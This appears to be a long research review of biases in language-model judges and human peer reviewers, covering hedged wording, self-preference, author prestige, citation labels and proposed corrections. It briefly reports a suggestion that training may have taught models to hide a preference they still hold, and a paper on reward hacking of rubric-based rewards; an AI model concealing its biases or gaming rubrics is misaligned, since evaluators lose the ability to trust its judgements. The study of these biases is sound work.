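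All six models rated the hedged versions lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the confident versions lower than the originals.

Comparisons with the originals are flawed because the rewriting instructions required Claude Opus 5 to remove every mention of an appendix, while the originals kept theirs. No reviewer saw the appendices, but a sentence that mentions further proofs or experiments might still raise a rating. The native-like and non-native-like versions are a fairer baseline because they also lost these mentions and contain about as many hedges as the originals. Compared with this baseline, all six models rated the confident papers almost no higher and the hedged papers between 0.1 and about 0.8 points lower.

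Macharla Vasu and colleagues also edited hedges and boosters separately and tested the results on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the ratings from all three models. Removing boosters from those papers lowered only Claude's ratings. Adding boosters to the hedged papers also lowered ratings, whereas a bias toward confident wording would be expected to raise them. A program made these edits from word lists, so some sentences may have become awkward or contradictory, with a "clearly" next to a "may", which could account for part of the drop.

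Heavy hedging can also change what a paper claims. In an example from the researchers' introduction, a method that works "while preserving" the content of a paper becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it, which leaves open whether the method succeeded. A careful human reviewer might mark that down too. The researchers checked the rewrites with automatic measures of similarity. On the measure of factual consistency, where 1 is best, the hedged versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing the hedges and boosters before the comparison raised the hedged versions to 0.935, so much of the difference came from these words. We can't tell from such a measure whether they altered only the tone or also the claims.

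The penalty appeared among both accepted and rejected papers, although for Gemini 3.5 Flash it was not statistically significant among the rejected ones. When tested on a subset of 126 papers with three differently worded neutral prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still favoured confident papers by ratios of 7.4 to 9.0. Claude had the strongest preference for confident papers of the six models, even though its ratings were closer to the human reviewers' ratings than those were to one another.

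#### Native and non-native English

The native-like papers did not do significantly better than the non-native-like ones, with ratios from 0.9 to 1.3. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues combined the two kinds of rewriting, confidence affected ratings more than language did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident non-native-like version higher for 24% of papers and the hedged native-like version higher for 4%.

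Finding no difference could mean that the rewrites were too subtle for the models to detect. To check, the researchers told them to give the writing substantial weight. GPT-5.5 then favoured the native-like versions by 6.8 to 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.3 to 1. Both models could detect the difference, but it did not affect their overall ratings without the instruction.

The models may still be biased against authors who write in a second language. The non-native-like version had a narrower vocabulary and more repetitive phrasing, but its grammar was correct. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues gave human readers abstracts with unconventional grammar, but this experiment didn't test how the models would respond to such grammar. A second-language author who hedges more than a native speaker would also face the penalty for hedging.

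### Research ideas

Ji and colleagues tested judges on short descriptions of research ideas, using a benchmark called SciStyleBench. It has three measures. The first, the style bias index, compares each styled version (P) with a neutral paraphrase (N) and a plain version (L) of the same idea:

SBI = average of |(J(P) − J(L)) − (J(N) − J(L))|.

The plain version cancels out, leaving the average of |J(P) − J(N)|, the absolute difference between the scores for the styled text and the paraphrase. Because the index ignores the sign, it measures how much scores move but not in which direction. A judge that scores one boastful idea a point too high and another a point too low has an index of 1, although it doesn't favour boasting on average. Random variation in the scores also raises the index.

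The other two measures are the substance recognition rate, which is how often a judge tells stronger ideas from weaker ones, and the adversarial win rate, which is how often strong ideas written plainly beat weak ideas written persuasively.

Ji and colleagues ran four general-purpose models as judges with no background literature, with a fixed set of papers from the field, and with papers retrieved for each idea. The style bias index averaged 0.566 points, the substance recognition rate 0.504 and the adversarial win rate 0.554. Both rates count a tie as a failure, so 0.5 is not the chance level. A judge that gives equal scores to half the pairs and gets the rest right would score 0.5. A low adversarial win rate therefore doesn't show that the judge scored the weak idea higher.

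One model, Llama-3.1-8B, also lowers the averages. With no background literature, it scored the strong idea higher in only 1% of the adversarial pairs. Without this model, the average style bias index would be 0.43, the recognition rate 0.62 and the adversarial win rate 0.70.

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, was the most swayed by style but also chose the stronger idea most often. With no background literature, its style bias index was 0.780, compared with 0.308 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.487 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It still chose the strong idea in 94% of adversarial pairs, compared with 63% for Qwen3.5-27B and 75% for DeepSeek-V3.2, because its scores also varied enough with substance to put the better idea first. More background did not reliably help. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received papers retrieved for each idea, its style bias index fell to 0.202, but it chose the strong idea in only 42% of adversarial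 pairs.

Style can matter even when it shifts scores only slightly, because many ideas compete for a few places. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in their plain versions and again in each style. Restyling changed 4.6% of the membership of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30. If a laboratory could test only 30 ideas, the wording would affect several of its choices.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by similar models. A judge that responds to style may show this tendency because its own writing has a recognisable style.

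A judge that chooses its own text over better human work might favour its own text in particular, or text by any language model. It might also have misjudged quality by missing what made the human work better.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the self-preference reported in earlier studies to judges' mistakes about quality. When a question is too hard for a model, the model tends to answer it wrongly and is also poor at judging other answers to it. It will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer over a right one, even without a preference for its own text. The remedy is to compare how often a judge wrongly chooses its own answers with how often it wrongly chooses matched answers from a control group of other models. If those rates were 30% and 27%, only 3 of the 30 percentage points would be self-preference.

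The study applied this kind of comparison to reproductions of four influential papers. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant, but some self-preference remained. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites earlier research that found judges favouring their own model family even after adjusting for answer quality.

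Self-preference varies between models and tasks. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and found some self-preference in every judge. It was strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and fairly weak in GPT-4o. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the strongest preference for Markdown and GPT-4o the weakest, but two models are too few to show that the biases are connected.

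*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that its frontier judges were not strongly inclined to pass answers from their own model family more often. This may be because deciding whether an answer is unsafe for a child depends less on taste than deciding which of two essays is better, but the benchmark did not test that explanation.

### Where these preferences may come from

One proposed cause is training on human preferences. Developers train chatbots to write answers that people rate highly, and if raters like headings or long answers, the model learns to produce them. When it acts as a judge, it may also score answers with those features higher. It would then favour its own answers partly because the same ratings shaped both its writing and its judging.

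Training could also turn a slight human preference into a strong one. If people choose the formatted answer 57% of the time, a model that always predicts the more likely choice will pick it every time. This would fit the gap between Soumik's annotators and the Gemini models. But the annotators' 57% is too uncertain to establish that people prefer formatted answers at all.

Zhou and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about what causes the persistent biases toward length and formatting. They attribute these biases to preferences that models acquire in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. The reward models trained on larger and more carefully filtered sets of human preferences were the most robust, which suggests that the quality of the preference data matters, but the models also differed in other ways. The study did not include a direct test, which would train the same model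 with and without human preference data and measure its bias each time.

The other main proposed explanation is familiarity. Researchers measure it by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word of a text. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. If judges give text higher scores for being predictable, they will favour their own writing and any style common in their training data.

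Familiarity may explain most of self-preference on health questions but much less of it on coding tasks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether nine open-weight judges still favoured their own texts when perplexity was similar, as they would not if familiarity were the whole explanation. It used a ratio that equals 1 when there is no self-preference. Among the most familiar texts, the ratio was 1.03 on health questions and 1.48 on coding tasks. The ratio on coding tasks was higher, at 1.88, when the judge recognised the text as its own. This is consistent with a judge favouring text because it recognises it as its own, although the texts that are easiest to recognise may also be the most typical of the judge's style.

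Familiarity also doesn't fully explain preferences between languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested the judge M-Prometheus-14B on pairs of answers, such as a correct one in Chinese and an incorrect one in English. The judge's preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge favored an English answer more if the competing answer was in Chinese.

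### Beside the human results

Both people and models can reward length that adds nothing. In the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, b was 0.28 for padded reviews. Soumik's length scores run from −0.12 to +0.44, but they can't be compared directly with that result because the judges saw both versions. The test of hedging is closer to Goldberg's design, since each model reviewer saw only one version at a time. The share of papers where the confident version scored higher, minus the share where the hedged version did, was 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.12 for GPT-5.5 and 0.09 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Goldberg's figure falls within this range, but it measures the effect of padding, not hedging. It was also lowered by differences in strictness between people, whereas each model was compared with itself.

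Language editing raised economists' stated chance of accepting a paper by 8.4 percentage points in the experiment by Feld and colleagues, and confident wording raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's acceptance rate by about 18 points, but comparing these figures is misleading. The first is a change in the probabilities that people reported. The second is a change in the share of papers whose ratings passed a threshold set by the researchers, and it would be smaller if Claude's ratings were further from that threshold. The texts also differed, since Feld's editors improved real drafts, while half the papers in Claude's comparison had far more hedges than their authors had used.

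People and models may even react to caution in opposite ways. Human readers gave higher quality ratings to abstracts that left the cause of a result ambiguous than to abstracts that asserted one, while all six model reviewers marked hedged papers down. But the bolder abstracts may have claimed more than the evidence supported, and the hedges may have weakened claims that the evidence did support, so a careful reader could object to both. Researchers would have to give people and models the same texts to find out whether models are less tolerant of caution. Among these experiments, only Soumik's formatting test did that, with two people and 30 pairs.

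## How author names and institutions sway human and model reviewers

Prestige cues are easier to test than style because researchers can change the author name, university or journal attached to a paper without changing the text. Testing style requires rewriting the text, which can also change the substance.

### Human reviewers

In 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported resubmitting twelve published articles to the psychology journals that had printed them. The original authors worked at prestigious American universities, but Peters and Ceci replaced their names and affiliations with invented, obscure ones. Editors and reviewers recognised three of the articles. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. Critics objected that Peters and Ceci had not resubmitted any articles under the original names for comparison. The journals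 rejected most submissions, and reviewers often disagree, so many of these articles might have been rejected even under their original names.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers the same finance manuscript and varied only the name on it. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42, had written it together. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, which was not available online. Reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. They knew their reviews would be part of a study, but not what it was testing.

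The reviewers submitted 534 reports. The main results come from the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, because a name in the invitation could affect who agreed to review.

| Author shown on the paper | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Early-career researcher | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

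The laureate's name helped the paper and the novice's name hurt it, compared with no name. Both authors worked at Chapman University, so the institution can't explain the difference. The reviewers also answered six questions about the paper, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures were appropriate. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six, which fits a halo effect. Inoua's name significantly lowered the ratings on three.

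Names also affected who agreed to review. Among researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted an invitation that named Smith, 30.7% accepted one without a name and 28.5% accepted one that named Inoua. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name in the invitation judged the paper less harshly than those who first saw it on the manuscript. Among them, the paper's disadvantage relative to an anonymous version was no longer statistically significant. Most of the evidence for a penalty therefore comes from reviewers who agreed before learning that the author was little known.

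The study used one paper in one field, and more reviews of that paper could not show how names affect others. Reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject it, so a name could easily change the recommendation. Names might have had less effect on an obviously excellent or hopeless paper. The contrast between the authors was also extreme, and few submissions come from Nobel laureates.

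Less dramatic cues have produced smaller effects. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, found little sign that an author's country or university changed how scientists rated an abstract. In 2000, Dimitri Christakis and colleagues gave physicians work from a lesser-known medical journal and attributed it either to that journal or to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The famous journal's name made only a small difference to the physicians' impressions, which was not statistically significant. These physicians were readers, though, and were not deciding whether to publish the work.

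Evidence from computer science conferences is harder to interpret because it is mostly observational. Eitan Frachtenberg and Kelly McConville (2022) compared computer systems conferences that hid authors' names from reviewers (double-blind) with those that showed them (single-blind). If reviewers favour prestigious authors, those authors should be more common at single-blind conferences. The results differed by measure of prestige. Authors with a high h-index, which combines the number of papers with how often others cite them, were more common at the double-blind conferences, while authors with many papers were more common at the single-blind ones. Authors also choose where to submit, so neither difference can be attributed to reviewers alone.

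In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 18,000 submissions to a single conference, ICLR 2026. As at NeurIPS, review is double-blind, but authors may post named versions of their papers online beforehand. Papers from higher-ranked institutions received higher ratings whether or not they were online, as would be expected if those institutions produced better papers. However, the rating gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions was 0.06 to 0.19 points larger for papers already online, on a scale from 0 to 10.

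That result depends partly on which authors' institutions are counted. The extra rise was statistically significant when Zhao and colleagues averaged over all of a paper's authors (p = 0.008), but not when they used only the first author (p = 0.31). Authors who post early also tend to come from higher-ranked institutions and may differ in other ways. But many reviewers probably never looked for the names, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of seeing them.

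Institutional rank mattered most for borderline papers. Among papers already online, each step up a ten-step institutional ranking, based on the highest-ranked author, raised the chance of an average rating of at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points. It raised the chance of reaching 2 or 7 by no more than 0.3 points. Many papers have ratings near 4.5, so a slight shift moves more papers past that mark than past 2 or 7.

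### A large audit of GPT-4o-mini

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten articles from the journal *PNAS* and varied the author by combining 40 invented names, chosen to suggest different genders and ethnic groups, with four real universities. Each high-prestige university had a low-prestige counterpart in the same state: Bridgewater State University for Harvard, and California State University, Stanislaus, for Stanford. Howell and colleagues also reworded the titles and abstracts until GPT-4o-mini no longer recognised the real authors. This matters because Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, among others, have found that models can infer likely authors from a title and abstract.

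Acting as an editor, the model scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. Acting as a specialist reviewer, it scored the paper, wrote comments and advised whether to reject it. Each task had its own prompt, and the researchers repeated every combination 50 times. Between December 2024 and February 2025 they collected 402,500 responses, including 500 for each prompt with no author shown.

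Showing an author's name raised the editor's score by about 1.3% and the reviewer's by 1.0%. It also lowered the rate at which the reviewer advised rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the 6.7% average. That estimate is less certain than the size of the audit suggests, because all 80,000 reviews with a name are compared with the same 500 without one. The model advised rejection in 41 of those 500 reviews (8.2%). If they were independent trials, chance alone could move that rate by more than two points either way. The published standard error is much smaller, but it may understate the uncertainty because it groups responses by author name, and the blinded reviews have no names to group by.

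The comparison between universities does not have this problem, because each kind of university appears in half of the 80,000 reviews. A low-prestige university lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, which is at most one point on the 100-point scale.

Howell and colleagues also tested many combinations of field, gender, ethnicity and prestige. With 65 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 96% chance of at least one false alarm even if no effect is real. They therefore applied the Holm correction, which sets stricter thresholds. The smallest p-value must fall below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails.

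| Effect on GPT-4o-mini's verdict | Estimate | Survives correction |
|---|---|---|
| Low prestige, editor's score: physical / biological / social sciences | −0.5% / −1.1% / −1.7% | Yes, in all three |
| Low prestige, reviewer's score: physical sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
| Low prestige, reviewer's score: biological sciences | −1.1% | No |
| Low prestige, advice to reject: all fields | +0.5 points | No |
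| Extra penalty for women at low-prestige universities, reviewer's score | −0.6% | Yes |
| Extra penalty for women at low-prestige universities, advice to reject | +1.6 points | Yes |
| Black authors at high-prestige universities, advice to reject | +1.2 points | No |

Women received slightly lower reviewer scores than men at the low-prestige universities and slightly higher scores at the high-prestige ones. Neither gap was reliable on its own, but the difference between the two gaps was. Averaged over all universities, gender and ethnicity changed the quality scores by 0.3% or less.

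The papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Prestige could change more decisions among ordinary submissions, which this audit did not include.

Howell and colleagues propose that GPT-4o-mini has learned to associate famous universities with successful careers. They asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, to invent CVs for the same authors, and it gave those at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations. It also described 55% of the men but only 31% of the women as tenured, yet GPT-4o-mini's review scores barely differed by gender. Even if both models share these associations, they do not translate directly into review scores.

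### Stated ratings and the probabilities behind them

A model can state the same rating for two authors and still lean toward one of them. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) measured both the rating and the leaning in *Justice in Judgment*. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 70B, 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Each prompt paired a paper with an invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities.

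Before a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. The stated rating in this study is the most probable one. The expected rating weights every number by its probability:

expected rating = Σ (rating × its probability).

Suppose a model reads the same paper under two universities and assigns these probabilities:

| Rating | Higher-ranked university | Lower-ranked university |
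|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| **Stated rating** | **6** | **6** |
| **Expected rating** | **6.25** | **5.95** |

The author sees a 6 either way, although the lower-ranked university has cost the paper 0.3 points in expectation.

Ministral 8B's bias towards higher-ranked universities appears much larger in its expected ratings than in its stated ones. For papers that ICLR had accepted, its stated rating was higher with the higher-ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons, lower in 1.5% and the same in the rest, giving a bias score, b, of 0.03. Its expected rating was higher in 68.6% and lower in 26.6%, giving a b of 0.42. All seven models whose probabilities the researchers could obtain favoured the higher-ranked universities on both measures.

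Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that later training may have taught the models to hide a preference they still hold. But rounding alone could produce this result, because a shift of 0.3 points changes a stated rating only if it changes which number is most probable. When Ministral's verdicts differed, they favoured the higher-ranked university by nearly 3 to 1 on both measures. Using expected ratings mostly broke ties and did not reveal a more one-sided preference. A difference of just 0.01 points in expected rating also counts as a win, so the 68.6% figure measures how often the university mattered, not how much.

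The hidden part of the preference matters if someone uses the rating probabilities. If a system ranks papers by expected rating, a small preference would decide between papers that are otherwise equal. If a system instead draws each rating at random according to the probabilities, then in the example above, 35% of papers from the higher-ranked university would get a 7, compared with 20% from the lower-ranked one.

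Some models also showed the preference in their stated ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated accepted papers higher with the higher-ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and lower in 7.4%. Every model also favoured an author with 100 publications at top venues over one with none. Some models mentioned the university in their reviews, and one wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

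The universities also differed by country. Five of the eight lower-ranked ones were in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Vietnam and China, and the authors' names matched the country. The higher-ranked ones were in the United States, Western Europe and China. Some of the effect could therefore come from the author's apparent nationality. Howell and colleagues avoided this by pairing universities within the same state, and their model still slightly favoured the famous ones.

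### Newer models and a null result

Zhao and colleagues tested five models from 2026 on 600 ICLR 2026 submissions. Each model read the abstract and introduction and chose a rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The prompt either left out the author or described one of three authors. The least prestigious was "a less established researcher with limited prior publications", and the most prestigious was a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

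Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 scored the senior researcher's papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than the less established researcher's. The increase in Claude Opus 5 was 0.5 points, which is equivalent to a quarter of the papers moving up one step, since ratings move in steps of two. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the same rise.

The average over all five models is less clear. Zhao and colleagues report 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another, though both appear to use the same prompt and the same parts of the paper. Both are positive, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on the exact size.

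Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of affiliation in two older open-weight models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave 165 ICLR 2026 papers an average score of 7.43 with no author named, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an obscure one. Pixtral-Large's averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi also inserted errors into 55 papers and found that a famous university did not make the models less likely to catch them.

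These models' scores barely varied with the papers either. When shown only the text, without an author, the models gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to groups of papers that human reviewers had scored from 3.4 to 6.8. They also missed 88% of the inserted errors when given an ordinary reviewing prompt. When scores are this uniform, as OpenReviewer's also were, a preference for certain authors or institutions is hard to detect. The obscure universities were also fictitious, so the models could not have learned a bias against them.

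It is unclear whether more capable models are more biased. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, attached invented CVs and famous names to abstracts and tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These cues changed the smaller models' scores less. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that a model with more knowledge of famous researchers could be easier to sway. But a small model might also seem resistant because its scores vary little overall.

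### Citations and source labels

Citations can also make an answer seem more authoritative. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) presents *AuthorityBench*, a set of 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Adding a citation, whether real or fabricated, increased hallucinations (false statements by the model) in all seven models tested. The prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference. Journal names likewise had a small effect on the physicians in Christakis's experiment, although neither test involved reviewing a paper.

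*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a procedure for testing judges in which Llama 3.3 70B adds one or two invented citations and academic jargon to a wrong answer without changing its claim. The procedure also makes the correct answer more casual, hedged or plain. If a judge then switches to the wrong answer, the cause may be the citations or the correct answer's new style.

The name of the language model that wrote a text can act as a prestige cue. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. Claude marked its own text down by 28 points when the label attributed it to Gemini. The labels affected which text was chosen as best more than they affected the separate ratings for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

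In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed both the model names and the writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. They then judged the sets on a 7-point scale. The wording of each element was fixed, so no model could recognise its own prose.

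Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With labels, all ten judges gave higher scores to sets described as "your own selection" than to sets described as coming from "another language model." The averages were about 4.9 and 4.5, whether or not the label was true. Labels are a separate cause of self-preference from the judging errors and familiarity described earlier.

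Brand names affect newer models less consistently. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (October 2026), Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Sergey". Compared with a human or neutral filename, an AI label lowered the scores Gemini gave by an average of 0.20 points and GPT's by 0.09, and raised Claude's by 0.12.

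Some individual documents showed larger effects than these averages. Claude scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under the Claude label than under rival labels, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower under its own label. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" on the exam answer and 0.35 points less on the book extract, which left an average difference of only 0.05. Popov had written all four documents, so none of these differences came from a model recognising its own prose. Reporting only the average could hide most of this bias, just as averaging over topics can hide a preference for formatting.

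Popov's result does not contradict that of Chae and colleagues. The phrase "your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, whereas a filename containing "Claude" may also suggest a particular level of quality. The way the label reaches the judge matters too. Popov's main test put the filename in the prompt, and in a small follow-up with Claude, uploading an actual file changed both the scores and the label's effect.

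### How the patterns compare

Human reviewers rewarded a famous name and penalised an unknown one. In Howell and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini appeared to favour papers with any author name over anonymous ones. Their estimates imply that a white male author at a low-prestige university received an editor's score about 0.3% higher than an anonymous author and had a rejection rate about 1.2 points lower, though the small blinded group makes this uncertain. The three models in Popov's test also scored files with a person's name higher than unlabelled files.

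The 2026 models that Zhao and colleagues tested behaved more like the finance reviewers. On average, they scored the less established researcher below an anonymous author and the senior researcher above one. The difference may come from the cue, since "limited prior publications", unlike the name of a little-known university, is an explicit reason for doubt.

One defence of using names is that a reviewer can't check everything, and an author's record is evidence about the parts left unchecked. If that were the whole explanation, names should matter less as reviewers see more of the paper. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the gap between the senior and the less established researcher was 0.39 points when the models read only the abstract, 0.32 with the introduction added and still 0.32 with the full main text. Huber's reviewers had the complete manuscript, and the name still greatly changed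 their recommendations. Neither result rules out a reasonable use of the author's record, because even a full paper leaves much that a reviewer can't verify, such as how carefully someone collected the data.

The human and model effects can't be compared by size. The 43-point gap in rejections between Smith and Inoua comes from a single paper that divided reviewers and from an extreme difference in fame between the two authors. GPT-4o-mini's half-point gap comes from a test that varied only the university, on papers that were unlikely to fail. Zhao and colleagues studied people and models on submissions to the same conference, but the models always received a description of the author, while the human reviewers may not have known who the authors were.

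A model that responds to names can also respond to the paper's content. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a finance paper that a model scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years, after the analysis accounted for the authors' university, publication record and editorial experience.

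## Four views on how to correct the bias

People who design reviews have proposed four responses to biases like these: hide the cue from the judge, break the judgement into parts, train the judge or adjust its scores, and leave style in because it gives the judge useful information. Few people hold only one of these views, and some treat names differently from prose.

### Hide the cue

The case for hiding whatever causes the bias is simplest for names. Reviewers can't favour a university whose name they don't see, and hiding it works even if they don't recognise their own bias. Huber and colleagues found that finance reviewers judged the same manuscript very differently depending on which author's name they were shown. The researchers call hiding the names of both authors and reviewers "a minimum requirement for an unbiased review process". Vernon Smith, the Nobel laureate whose name had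 helped the manuscript, co-wrote the study.

Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, makes the same case based on a trial at the journal *Functional Ecology*, where he was an editor. He argues that anonymity can make review fairer even if it sometimes fails, in response to critics who object that reviewers often guess who wrote a paper. He also argues against making anonymity optional. Authors from wealthy countries gain most from being identified, so they are the least likely to choose anonymity and would keep their advantage.

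Mahbub and Feng (2025) apply this reasoning to model judges in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. They argue that a judge is less likely to favour its own answer if it can't tell which one is its own. They replace a few words in that answer with synonyms to make it harder to recognise.

Style is harder to hide, because every text has one. The usual method is style normalisation, which rewrites all the texts in the same style before judging. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), which compares research ideas from four sources, converts each idea into a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method of 449 to 866 words. Every method must include equations and explain them. The stated aim is to make judges "score substance rather than surface technicality".

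The same procedure deletes notes in which one of the idea generators lists design choices it left unresolved. No other source includes such notes, so a judge might penalise that generator for disclosing these choices. But an unresolved choice is part of the idea, so deleting the note removes some substance as well as style.

Hiding a cue assumes that it can be separated from the substance, and that the judge can't recover it or find a substitute. If these assumptions hold, hiding names should shrink the gap between famous and unknown authors, most of all among reviewers who fail to guess the author. Normalising a plain and a styled version of the same text should bring their scores closer together without making the judge worse at finding planted errors.

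### Structure the judgement

A judge who gives only an overall verdict has to decide privately what counts and how much, so good prose can sway the result without anyone noticing. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony in MIT Sloan Management Review, proposes a remedy for business decisions called the Mediating Assessments Protocol, in which decision-makers assess several factors separately before they make the overall choice. Kahneman told *The Washington Post* (in an interview carried by the NZ Herald) that one of the protocol's purposes is "basically to delay intuition".

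Warning people about bias may do little to correct it, although it would be easier. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony write in *Before You Make That Big Decision…* that in their experience "awareness of the effects of biases has done little to improve" business decisions, though they are writing about executives, not peer reviewers. The NIH's separate scores for grant applications follow a similar approach.

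*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single score from a model judge doesn't show why the judge gave it, and leaves the judge open to "non-semantic cues". It recommends a rubric of explicit criteria that are independent of one another and can be checked one by one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites psychology research on halo effects in human raters as a reason to show a model one criterion at a time.

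Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, make the argument for training. They say that reward models trained on preferences "tend to overfit superficial artifacts" such as length and formatting, and that factual correctness must outweigh clarity of style. One of their methods has a judge decide whether an answer meets each criterion and then combines the results with a formula:

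r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3.

Rubric weights limit the influence of style only if the judge applies each criterion separately. For example, a medical rubric might give 1.0 for the right diagnosis (essential), 0.7 for an explanation of the cause (important) and 0.3 for a clear layout (optional). An answer that meets the first two but has a poor layout scores 1.7/2.0, or 0.85, so better layout can add only 0.15. But if the judge also credits a missing explanation because the layout is neat, the layout is worth 1.0/2.0, or 0.5.

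The criteria must also cover what matters. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely misses some possible standard of quality. They also warn that splitting up a judgement can make it harder to notice what the whole text lacks. A badly chosen list can even reward style. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many criteria only check whether an answer contains something, and that long, heavily formatted answers can satisfy some of them.

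If scoring each criterion separately works as its supporters expect, reformatting a text should change its clarity score but not its correctness score. The weight given to clarity should then limit how much the total score changes.

### Train the judge or adjust its scores

Another approach is to let the judge see the style, measure how much it matters and correct for it. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard could reward models for writing long answers. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, proposed keeping the votes as they are and adding style to the statistical model that turns them into a ranking. With length as the only style feature, the model is

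P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz), where z = (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B).

The β terms are the strengths of the two models, L is the length of each answer, and γ is how strongly length sways voters. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. Because the formula divides by the total length, it treats answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) as nearly equal in length, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens as very different.

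Suppose A and B are equally strong, A writes 600 tokens, B writes 200 and γ is 1. Then z is 0.5 and A wins 62% of the votes. A ranking without the length term would put A ahead, but a regression with the term attributes A's extra wins to length and ranks the models as equals. Li and colleagues also include terms for the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements.

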